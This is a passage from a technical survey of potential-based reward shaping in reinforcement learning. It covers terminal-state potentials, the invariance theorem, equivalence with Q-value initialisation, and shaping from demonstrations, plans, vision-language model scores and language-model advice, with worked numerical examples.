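In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) explains the condition with a similar case. One end state has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the second becomes the better choice when γ exceeds 10/99. The original theorem left F undefined for moves out of a goal state, which is reasonable because no such moves exist. But it did not fix the goal's potential, which enters F on the move into the goal.

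Setting F itself to zero on the last move, as Grześ had proposed earlier, doesn't work. An agent that took the long route would then keep the 0.525 it should give back at the goal. Its return would be 1.18, so the agent would choose the long route.

The same condition explains why even a constant bonus for every move can change the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward amounts to using the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is −1. Since the potential must be 0 when the episode ends, the last move must add 0 − (−1) = 1, which makes up for the later bonuses the agent misses by finishing. If the last move adds only 0.1 like the others, the agent has a reason to delay finishing.

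When the other potentials are negative, setting the final potential to zero gives the agent a positive shaping term for ending the episode, even by failing. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gives a shaping term of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. The shaping terms add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so avoiding the lava is still optimal. But early in training, a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava.

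### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of moves, wherever the agent is. Grześ requires zero potential in that last state too, as do Müller and Kudenko, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep its ordinary potential. Either choice can be correct, depending on what the learning algorithm does at the cut-off.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. After termination, the agent can collect no more reward. Truncation means only that time ran out, so the algorithm adds its own estimate of the last state's value, which is called bootstrapping.

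If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real end, the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return. Suppose the potentials in the two-route example were twice as large and episodes stopped after four moves. An agent that walked to y₄ would keep 0.9⁴ × 1.6 = 1.05, more than it could get from the short route. The last potential must therefore be zero in this case to keep the optimal policy unchanged.

If the algorithm bootstraps, its estimate for the last state is already on the shaped scale, roughly V(s_T) − Φ(s_T). Writing s for the state before it, the target for the last move is

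r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = r + γV(s_T) − Φ(s)

The potential of s_T cancels, but only if F includes it. Setting it to zero in F would wrongly lower the target by γΦ(s_T).

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a reason to bootstrap at the time limit when the limit is there only to make training convenient. In a small grid world with two goals, a Q-learning agent that treated every time limit as a terminal state failed to learn the policy that is best without a limit.

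The leftover potential has little effect in long episodes because it is heavily discounted. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's episodes last up to 324 moves, and at γ = 0.99 an episode of that length reduces the last potential to about 4 per cent of its size. If the limit were 50 moves, 61 per cent would remain at the end of a full-length episode.

### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any additive term other than a difference of potentials may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Each such term does harm under some combination of dynamics and true reward, but it may be harmless in the task at hand. The raw bonus of 0.02 per matching step in the two-route example is not a difference of potentials, yet an agent that maximises the total still takes the short route.

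F can change which plan is optimal if, from the same state, it adds d more to the return of plan A than to that of plan B. Suppose the true reward makes B better than A by d/2 and every other plan far worse. B is then optimal for the task, but A is better by d/2 once F is included. In the two-route example, a bonus of 0.001 per matching step adds 0.0041 to the return of the long route. That is too little to change the choice when the short route leads by 0.1539, but it would be enough if the goal gave slightly more reward when reached from the long side, cutting the lead to 0.002. Differences of potentials cannot change the choice because they add the same total to every plan from a given state.

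The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might lead to any other. A designer usually knows more, for instance that an agent on a grid can't jump across it. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that such knowledge often doesn't let the designer use any other shaping terms. Even when some transitions are ruled out in advance, differences of a bounded potential are still the only additive terms that preserve the optimal policy under all dynamics that remain possible, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions might lead to them. For example, the designer gains no further options on a grid where only the positions of the walls are unknown.

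If the dynamics and the true reward are both known, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. A new reward r₂ has the same optimal policies as the old reward exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[r₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. The designer can choose it freely, and can then make each inferior action worse than the best one by any positive amount. Potential-based shaping uses only the first freedom: it changes the values and leaves the gaps between actions as they were. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant widens or narrows all the gaps in proportion. Moving reward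 between the possible outcomes of an action, without changing its average, alters neither.

A penalty of 0.6 for stepping back from y₄ to y₃ is safe in this sense, although no potential produces it, because stepping back there was already the wrong action. But if the door from y₄ into the goal is locked, the agent must go back and around by the short route, which takes seven moves and is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53. The penalty lowers that value to −0.07, so the agent does better to stay at y₄ forever.

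The bonus of 0.02 narrowly fails Skalse and colleagues' condition because it changes the set of optimal policies. It breaks the tie at y₁, so turning back is no longer optimal there. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is still optimal for the task, however, which is all most designers need.

To check the condition, the designer has to know which actions are optimal in every state, and someone who knows that has little reason to train an agent. With a potential, the designer doesn't need to know the optimal actions.

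### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem leaves open what a potential does to learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an exact answer for Q-learning. Compare two agents that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping term and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the true reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose that up to some point the second agent's estimates have stayed exactly Φ above the first's. On the next experience, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

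r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same number, so the two sets of estimates still differ by Φ. Within any one state, that difference is the same for all actions, so the agents behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates. The usual rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and softmax, which gives actions with higher estimates higher probabilities. Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms such as Sarsa.

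A potential is thus a first guess at the values. Training can correct a bad guess, but it doesn't remove the effect of a raw bonus. Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting point if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls suitably. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, 50 updates towards a fixed target leave 0.5 per cent of the original error. In practice the targets depend on other estimates, which also start out wrong, so the error takes longer to fade.

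The error can last if the agent stops exploring. Suppose all estimates in the two-route example start at zero. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. If its first move is to y₁, the shaping term of 0.18 raises the estimate for that move above zero. The estimate for x₁ is still zero, so the agent never tries the short route, even though that route is optimal under both the original and the shaped reward.

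A bad guess can also make learning very slow. Wiewiora warns that when the estimates start below the true values, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start too high and the environment is deterministic, the growth is polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and the agent moves on to another.

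Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko set Φ equal to V* on a 25 × 25 grid, which makes the shaped reward zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. Agents whose value estimates started at zero converged quickly, but those whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps. With estimates starting at 1, an agent has to try every action before it can tell them apart. With estimates starting at −1, the first poor action it tries looks better than the actions it hasn't tried.

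The size of the potential also matters. When potentials are positive, a small improvement can bring a negative shaping term, because discounting reduces the next state's whole potential, not just the increase. If the long route in the example continued with potentials rising by 0.2 per step, the shaping term would fall to zero once the potential reached 1.8. A high potential just before the goal also makes the last move unattractive at first. At y₄ the agent gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for entering the goal, but with potentials twice as large it would get −0.6. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids this by capping the potential at 0.9 where the goal is worth 1.

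When an agent keeps its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting estimates directly, which is simpler than shaping. This is hard to do with a neural network, so shaping remains useful, but the equivalence between the two methods is less exact. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a version of the equivalence for agents that learn a policy together with an estimate of state values. It holds exactly only if the program does not rescale rewards during training, but their program does, as do many others.

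In the lava task experiments, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with the sparse reward alone. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, made no detectable difference. When agents instead received a raw bonus for progress, using the same kind of distance signal but with no penalty for moving away, none of 20 runs learned the task.

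The shortest-path potential also failed in some cases. On a task with a wall in place of the lava, some agents with a narrow view got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward a negative potential gives for standing still, so they shifted the potential to give a small penalty instead. Some agents still got stuck, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation.

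## Potentials built from demonstrations and plans, and how well they work

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever values the designer gives the potential Φ, but those values affect how the agent explores and so how long it takes to find an optimal policy. Researchers have computed potentials from plans since at least 2008 and from demonstrations since at least 2015. Their experiments show that a flawed plan or demonstration often still helps, but that a badly built potential can make an agent do worse than it would without shaping.

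### Potentials from demonstrations

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, scored each action by how close the agent is to a state in which the demonstrator took that action:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ)

The maximum runs over the demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator chose a. The potential is 1 if the demonstrator took a in exactly the current state, and it falls towards 0 as the distance to the nearest s_d grows. The designer picks σ to set how far each demonstrated step's influence reaches. Potentials that depend on the action need an extra condition to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

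The two-route example shows why the action belongs in the formula. If Φ measured only closeness to a demonstrated state, it would be 1 everywhere on the long route. At y₂, stepping forward and stepping back would both give a bonus of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the potential would keep the agent on the route but favor neither direction.

In a pole-balancing task, Brys and colleagues gave the agent a 128-step demonstration by a near-optimal policy that made random moves 5 per cent of the time. The agent learned much faster than one without a demonstration. With very long demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, shaping worked less well than a decision tree fitted to the same data. The tree smooths out the random moves, but in the potential each one makes a wrong action look good somewhere.

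Brys and colleagues also tested demonstrators of different quality in a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. A poorly trained agent averaged 962 points, a hand-written rule 1,250, a person 1,924 and a near-optimal agent 2,619. A single recorded run from any of them made learning faster, and the final scores matched or beat those of the other methods tested. In this game, they used the potential only to set the agent's starting estimates, because also adding the shaping term gave worse results. The designer therefore has to set both σ and the height of the potential and decide how to apply it, and they say their method still needs tuning for each task.

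Suay, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping by Demonstration*, compared this similarity potential with one based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the demonstrations. The similarity potential sped up learning because it captures local detail, but the potential based on the inferred reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

Measuring the distance to every stored step becomes less useful when states have many dimensions. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, instead trained a network to estimate how probable each state and action is among the demonstrations, and set

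Φ(s, a) = c · log(p(s, a) + ε)

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite where the demonstrator never went. A second version used c times the output of a network trained to distinguish demonstrated steps from generated ones.

The task was to insert a peg into a hole with a simulated robot arm. Without demonstrations, the agent never found the hole. With near-optimal demonstrations, the density version succeeded in all five runs and the other version in four. Wu and colleagues then simplified the task and made the demonstrations worse. The demonstrator lifted the peg too high, and some of its actions pointed the wrong way in places the best path has to cross. Agents with either potential still learned the optimal policy. Agents that had to imitate the demonstrator as part of their training objective learned it when the task reward had a weight of 0.01, but not when the weight was 0.0001.

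On a real arm, the shaped agent found a good policy in about 200 episodes, but then its performance dropped. It had begun to straighten the demonstrated path to save time, and the peg hit the holder more often. This fits the theory, which predicts that the agent keeps optimising the task reward after the demonstration has stopped being useful and may get worse for a while before improving. Wu and colleagues also warn that if the estimated density rises too sharply around the demonstrated steps, training can get stuck in a local optimum.

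Both potentials need to know the demonstrator's actions, which a video doesn't provide. Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, used only the states. At each moment, the agent's goal g is the state the demonstrator reached one move later, and

Φ(s, g) = −(distance from s to g)

The goal is part of what the agent observes, so Φ is still a function of the state. D-Shape also reuses each experience with substitute goals taken from states the agent reached, so the agent learns how to reach goals in general.

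The experiments used square grids with 10, 20 or 30 cells on a side and a reward of −1 per move until the agent reached the opposite corner. Flawed demonstrations led to the wrong cell, between 2 and 12 steps from the goal. D-Shape learned the optimal route in every case, and in fewer steps than a raw bonus based on the same distance. The raw bonus also led the agent to the optimal route at a weight of 1, but drew the agent away from that route at a weight of 25.

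Even the worst of these demonstrations was mostly right, ending 6 steps from the goal on a 20 × 20 grid where the shortest route takes 38 moves. D-Shape also handled demonstrators that lingered for up to five moves in each state or skipped some states. None of the grids had obstacles, and a demonstrator that leads the agent into a dead end would be a harder test. Most of the gain came from the potential and the rest from the substitute goals. Showing the agent the demonstrated states without either did not improve on ordinary Q-learning.

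### Potentials from plans

A plan gives the agent an ordered list of subgoals, so the natural potential is the number of subgoals reached. *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2008) used this potential in a maze where an agent had to collect flags and carry them to a goal. The planner worked with rooms and flags, while the agent worked with individual cells.

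If states outside the plan have potential zero, an agent that has reached step 5 loses all five steps' worth of potential by leaving the plan. This is harmful when the plan is wrong and step 6 can't follow step 5, because every way out of step 5 then lowers the agent's potential. Grześ and Kudenko therefore gave states outside the plan the potential of the last planned state the agent had visited. Flawed plans still slowed learning in their maze, and in some cases the agent did worse than one with no plan.

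Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, found a reason for such failures in the formula itself. Their version of the plan potential is

Φ(s) = R × (highest step reached so far) / (number of steps in the plan)

where R is the reward at the goal. With R = 1 and the five-move plan of the long route, it gives exactly the potentials 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 from the two-route example.

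The trouble comes from the cost of waiting. An agent that stays at the same step of the plan gets (γ − 1)Φ on each move, which is a loss proportional to its potential. The gain from reaching the next step does not grow in the same way. Suppose the agent goes from potential Φ₁ to Φ₂ and then makes n moves without reaching another subgoal. The discounted shaping terms add up to

γⁿ⁺¹Φ₂ − Φ₁

This total stays positive only while γⁿ⁺¹ > Φ₁/Φ₂. Under the linear formula, the ratio Φ₁/Φ₂ approaches 1 as the plan goes on, so the agent has less and less time. If each step instead multiplies the potential by a constant b, the ratio is always 1/b:

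Φ(s) = R × b^(highest step reached) / b^(number of steps)

The table gives the number of moves for which the total remains positive at γ = 0.99.

| Subgoal just reached | Linear potential | Exponential potential, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 67 | 343 |
| 6th | 17 | 343 |
| 11th | 8 | 343 |
| 16th | 5 | 343 |

In the household task, a robot had to fetch two keys, unlock two doors, recharge itself and reach a goal. Ordinary Q-learning learned to do this reliably within 500,000 moves in 40 per cent of runs. Both potentials made learning reliable, even though the plan didn't specify which key opens which door. Müller and colleagues then added ten pointless steps to the start of the plan, making the eleventh subgoal the first useful one. Under the linear potential, an agent that reached this subgoal had eight moves to find the next one before the shaping terms added up to a net loss. Agents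 learned to avoid the later subgoals, and their success rate stayed at zero throughout training, whereas the exponential potential still worked.

The linear potential met every condition of the invariance theorem in both cases, so the pointless steps did not change the optimal policy. But the agents did not find that policy in 500,000 moves, and did worse than agents with no plan.

The exponential potential also worked on a crafting task based on Minecraft, even though the plan's steps were in an impossible order. In the plan, the agent gathers four pieces of wood before making planks, but the agent could carry only one piece at a time. After 150,000 moves, all ten runs succeeded reliably. Q-learning without a plan never succeeded. A hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each subgoal also never succeeded, because it works only if the plan allows at least one workable order.

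The exponential formula gives the early steps of a long plan almost no potential. With b = 32 and ten steps, the first subgoal's potential is 32⁻⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the goal's reward. The agents in these experiments could still compare such small numbers because they kept their estimates in a table. In a neural network, ordinary approximation errors would be much larger than them. A smaller base would help a network. With b = 2, the first of ten subgoals has a potential of 1/512 of the goal's reward, and the formula still allows 67 moves after every subgoal.

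A plan can slow the search even when it is short. In the two-route example, an agent that starts with all estimates at zero and doesn't explore usually settles on the short route if there is no shaping. Its estimates become positive one state at a time, starting from the goal. They reach the start after three successes on the short route or five on the long one, and about 89 per cent of agents settle on the short route. With the linear plan potential, an agent gets stuck on the long route unless it completes the short one three times before it first steps to y₁. Only 1 agent in 24, or about 4 per cent, does so. Random exploration would eventually correct the others, but far more agents would need correcting with the plan than without it.

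Plans from language models have their own faults. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri and colleagues, 2024) examined tasks with random outcomes, simplified so that every action has a fixed result. The models' plans were usually incomplete and consistently failed to reach the goal, and shaping with them did not help the agents. A potential built from such a plan rises until the plan stops. Every move after that lowers the agent's potential, so the shaping mildly penalizes exploration where the agent needs it.

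Bhambri and colleagues therefore added a verifier, a program that checks the model's proposed steps and returns errors for the model to correct. A verifier can make a plan complete and legal, but it doesn't make the plan short. The language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones leave out far fewer steps, so incomplete plans are probably a smaller problem now than unnecessary detours.

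### Scale and offset

Even a perfect hint can fail if its numbers don't suit the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko explain this through the first update. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀. When the agent first tries an action, Q-learning moves the estimate towards r + F + γQ₀, so the estimate rises only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

For a hint to work straight away, moves to a higher potential should meet this condition and other moves should not. In the two-route example, with Q₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. The shaping terms on the first four moves of the long route run from 0.18 down to 0.12, so the agent's estimate for each move rises after it tries that move. If the designer halves the potentials, the terms run from 0.09 down to 0.06 and the estimates fall instead. The agent then tries the short route, where its estimate is still 1. This helps here because the suggested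 route is a detour, but it would waste time if the suggestion were good.

The designer can't solve the problem by making the potentials very large. The last move into the goal should also look attractive, which requires

Φ(s) < (goal reward) − (1 − γ)Q₀

The potentials need a lower limit so that ending the episode anywhere but the goal looks unattractive. With a goal reward of 1, no other rewards and Q₀ = 0, the potentials must lie between 0 and 1.

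The designer can adjust the potentials with an offset. As with a constant bonus, adding b/(γ − 1) to every potential outside the end states raises each shaping term except the last by b. Müller and Kudenko choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the usual reward per move, so that both drop out of the condition.

They tested this on a grid with a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. The starting estimates were −1, 0 or 1. When the only reward was at the goal, agents with the matching offset quickly learned the optimal route. Agents with any other offset made no progress in 250,000 moves, although they had the same information about the goal's location.

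The offset has a side effect when an episode ends, because end states must keep a potential of zero. With a reward of −1 per move, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, the matching offset is b = 1, which lowers every other potential by 20. The agent then receives an extra reward of 20 when the episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. Some agents learned quickly under these settings, but others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

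The same effect explains opposite results in two tasks with neural networks. In Cart Pole, an agent gets 1 for every step that a pole stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. An offset of 1 at γ = 0.99 would lower the potentials by 100, so dropping the pole would earn a bonus of 100 at once. Keeping the pole up is still optimal, but an agent finds this bonus first. Agents learned faster than without shaping when the offset was zero or negative, but hardly learned to balance the pole when it was positive.

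In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per move. The potential was the car's speed, an imperfect hint because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction. Ending early means success in this task, so an extra reward for ending helps. The agent solved the task reliably only with an offset of 0 or 1, and an offset of 1 gave the best policies.

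### Scores from a vision-language model

A plan or a distance formula needs someone to define the subgoals or the distance. In their 2026 work on simulated robot arms, Müller and Kudenko obtained the potential from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The model receives a one-sentence goal and two camera images, and chooses the image that looks closer to the goal. A second network learns a score u(s) for each image, such that

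P(image 1 preferred) = exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂))

The potential is then

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(u(s))

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system continues to collect choices and retrain the score during training, so the potential changes along the way.

Müller and Kudenko used two small open models, with 16 and 8 billion parameters, and compared the models' choices with the true distances. Always picking the same image would be right 49.5 per cent of the time. They also gave other agents scores learned in the same way, but added them to the true reward as a raw reward. They ran each combination five times, and the table compares the results with those of agents that had only the sparse reward.

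| Task | Correct choices (%) | Scores as a potential | Scores as a raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3 | better | better |
| Top burner | 70.2 | better | poor policies |
| Light switch | 60.4 | better | poor policies |
| Press button | 59.4 | better | poor policies |
| Open window | 54.7 | better | better |
| Open door | 48.5 | slightly better | worse |
| Open drawer | 47.7 | slightly better | worse |

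The accuracy of the model's choices doesn't predict whether the raw reward works. The raw reward did well when accuracy was 54.7 per cent and badly when it was 70.2 per cent, presumably because the effect depends on which states the model misjudges. On the button task, agents with the potential overtook agents with a hand-designed dense reward, which was not potential-based and led to worse policies.

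One of the models was strongly biased towards the second image, choosing it in at least 80 per cent of comparisons. Because the order of the images was random, these choices mostly cancelled out, which weakened the hint but did not make it misleading.

To test the effect of wrong choices directly, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that knew the right answer but gave the wrong one at a fixed rate. On the door task, with 20 runs for each rate, agents learned clearly faster once at least 60 per cent of the answers were right. When most answers were wrong, agents at first did worse than those trained on the sparse reward alone. In the end, though, even agents given only wrong answers did better than those trained without shaping.

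This seems to contradict the household task, where a poor potential was worse than none. The likely explanation is a difference in how well the agents search without help. In the robot tasks, many agents with the sparse reward never reached the goal, so almost anything that made them move around more was an improvement. In the household task, Q-learning succeeded in 40 per cent of runs on its own, and a bad potential could lower that rate.

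### Starting values from a language model's advice

Kadkol and Wong use language-model advice without adding anything to the reward. Their value start sets the agent's first estimates to the returns that the advice tends to produce, in four steps:

1. They run the advice program for 200 episodes, keep all of them, and train a network to imitate its actions. The program reads the full state of the grid, whereas this clone sees only the small window that the agent will see.
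2. They run the clone for another 200 episodes and record the discounted return that follows each observation o.
3. They fit a network V(o) to these returns. Failed episodes count too, since they show which observations tend to lead nowhere.
4. They copy V into the agent's network so that Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

The agent therefore starts with an estimate of which situations are promising but no preference between actions. The clone is needed because the values should come from a policy with the same limited view as the agent.

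The advice also guides exploration. With probability ε/2 the agent acts at random, with probability ε/2 it follows the advice, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Over the first fifth of training, ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the advice determines a quarter of the moves at first and one in 40 later.

For the main experiment, Kadkol and Wong started with correct advice for UnlockPickup, which has eight sub-skills, and replaced one or two of five selected sub-skills with random actions. This gave 5 variants with one fault and 10 with two, and they ran each variant five times. When the fault was in walking to the door, following the advice alone earned a return of about 0.56, yet agents learned almost as fast as with the mildest faults. When the fault was in finding the box, agents reached a similar return only near the end of training. In both cases, the agents ended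 up performing better than the advice alone.

With two faults, most variants reached a high return after 1 to 1.5 million moves. The worst combination was walking to the door and finding the box. Its returns levelled off around 0.6 and varied widely between runs.

The agents that copied the advised actions began with high returns, which then collapsed. When the advice was faulty on picking up the key and finding the box, their returns had recovered only to about 0.2 after two million moves.

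Every agent that used the exploration rule also had one of the two kinds of start, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the value start and how much from occasionally following the advice. The experiment also used only random actions as faults, which slow the agent down but don't consistently mislead it. Kadkol and Wong tested deliberately poor rules that do contain consistent errors, but only with the action-copying start.

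The two-route example shows what a consistent error could do. By Wiewiora's equivalence, starting a table of estimates at V has the same effect as starting it at zero and shaping with Φ = V. Suppose the advice is to take the long route, and to turn back if the agent is on the short one. The values of following it are then 0.656 at the start, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 along the long route, and 0.590 and 0.531 at x₁ and x₂. In a predictable world like this one, the shaped reward r + γV(s′) − V(s) is the advantage of a move over the advice:

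| Move | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Any move on the long route | 0 |
| start → x₁ | −0.125 |
| x₁ → x₂ | −0.112 |
| x₂ → goal | +0.469 |

The short route adds up to 0.154 when discounted to the start, which is exactly its true lead over the long route. But the agent has to make two moves that look bad before the one that looks good. It starts with no preference between actions, but after it tries x₁ once, its estimate for that move drops below its estimate for y₁. An agent that always takes the move with the highest estimate then settles on the long route every time, compared with about 11 per cent of the time without any hint. Only random moves can correct this, and the exploration rule makes half of the exploratory moves follow the advice, which repeats the detour.

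The comparison between a starting value and a potential is less exact with a neural network. In a table, the estimate for an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries that action. But a network uses the same weights for all observations, so learning about one situation also changes the estimates for others, including ones the agent has never seen. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko did not try to match their offsets to the networks' starting estimates.

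The agent receives a shaping term on every move, but a starting value is stored only in the network's weights, where training can overwrite it. Brys and colleagues noticed that the initial bias can fade quickly even with simpler learners, and in the pole-balancing task they also added the shaping term to maintain it. Kadkol and Wong's action-copying agents collapsed within the first million moves, which shows how thoroughly a deep network can lose this bias. Both good and bad advice in the starting values may therefore disappear sooner than the table calculation suggests.

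## Advice about actions and changing subgoals: where the guarantee is lost

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy assumes that the potential depends only on the state and stays fixed. Many kinds of advice don't meet these conditions. A demonstration is advice about actions, a plan's current subgoal changes during an episode, and a learned score changes during training. Shaping can handle each of these with a small change to the method, but at least two published methods got that change wrong.

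### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that rate an action in a given state. The potential that Brys and colleagues built from demonstrations is of this kind. The shaping term becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms still telescope, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the agent's choice. For every policy,

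Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

so different actions in the same state lose different amounts. To choose correctly, the agent has to add the potential back and take the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Without this step, good advice can lead the agent away from the recommended action. Suppose the designer of the two-route example correctly recommends the short route, with a potential of 0.5 for the move from the start to x₁ and zero for every other move. The recommended move gives F = 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The short route has a shaped return of 0.31 and the long route still has 0.6561, so an agent that compares shaped values takes the long route. It does so for any potential above 0.1539 on the recommended move.

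The cause is the timing of the bonus and the loss. In the middle of an episode, the agent receives γΦ(s′, a′) on the move before the recommended one and loses Φ on the recommended move itself, so when it chooses whether to take that move, only the loss is still to come.

Adding the potential back also makes the advice work, because shaping then has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates, as it does with potentials of states. With Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next, an agent that chooses by Q′ + Φ behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose estimates started higher by Φ(s, a). In the example, it starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the move to x₁ and zero for the move to y₁, so it tries the recommended move first and then learns the true value from experience.

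Designers can easily forget to add the potential back in hierarchical agents, where a manager picks subgoals and a worker tries to reach them. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) rewards the manager for choosing subgoals that the worker reaches predictably, using a potential that depends on both the state and the manager's action, the chosen subgoal. Srivastava and Jerath argue that the optimal policy stays the same because all the terms cancel except those at the start and end of the episode. But the starting term depends on the manager's own choice, so the cancellation doesn't prove that the optimal policy is unchanged. If predictable subgoals have a high potential and the manager doesn't add it back, the shaped values favour unpredictable ones.

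Agents trained with the bonus outperformed two earlier hierarchical methods on navigation tasks with a simulated robot. This suggests that the bonus helps learning, but doesn't show that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a potential of states can change while the agent learns, provided that the shaping term uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

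F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the arrival times in s and s′. When the agent leaves a state, it gives back the potential it received on arrival, even if the state's potential has changed since. The shaping terms from any state onward therefore add up to −Φ(s, t), whatever the agent does next.

A program breaks this rule if it looks up the old state's potential again after the move. Suppose y₂ has a potential of 0.4 when the agent arrives and 0.2 by the time it leaves. The agent gains 0.81 × 0.4 and loses only 0.81 × 0.2, both discounted to the start, so it keeps a bonus of 0.162. If this happens in every episode, the long route returns 0.818, which is more than the short route's 0.81.

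The proof contradicted a published opinion that an agent can't settle on a policy until its rewards have settled. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 moves. Every time the agent entered a cell, the program gave that cell a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the potential's upper limit was the cell's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. In both versions, agents learned the 41-move route within 1,000 episodes, although they took longer than agents without shaping.

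When several agents learn together, potentials that change over time preserve the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. They can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a coordination game for two agents, unshaped agents learned the best joint policy less than 10 per cent of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often because they explored differently.

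A potential that changes during learning causes a further problem, because the agent's estimates date from different times. Suppose the start's potential was 0.2 when the agent last tried the short route and is zero now. The agent's estimate for the short route is still 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61, while its up-to-date estimate for the long route is 0.656. It therefore keeps taking the long route until a random move leads it to try the short one again. The optimal policy has not changed, and enough exploration will correct the mistake, but learning takes longer.

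Müller and Kudenko rely on this theorem when they keep retraining the score from their vision-language model. Bahrpeyma examines when such guarantees hold in modern training programs, including those with replay buffers, which store past moves for the agent to learn from again. The shaping terms stored with these moves can come from many versions of the potential. A program can avoid mixing versions by recomputing both potentials with the current version whenever it reuses a move.

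A designer can also use a changing potential to pass on new advice during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed that Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting estimates doesn't hold when the potential changes, because a starting estimate can't include information that arrives later.

### Turning any bonus into a potential

It can be hard to express advice as a potential. Suppose a designer wants to encourage the same action in two successive states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, the difference is zero, and the agent receives no encouragement in the first state. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted designers to be able to write down the bonus itself, R†(s, a), and have a program find a potential that produces it. This requires

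γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

which rearranges to

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

The second equation has the same form as the one for Q, with −R† as the reward. A program can therefore learn Φ as it learns Q, from the same moves, and use the latest estimates for shaping:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

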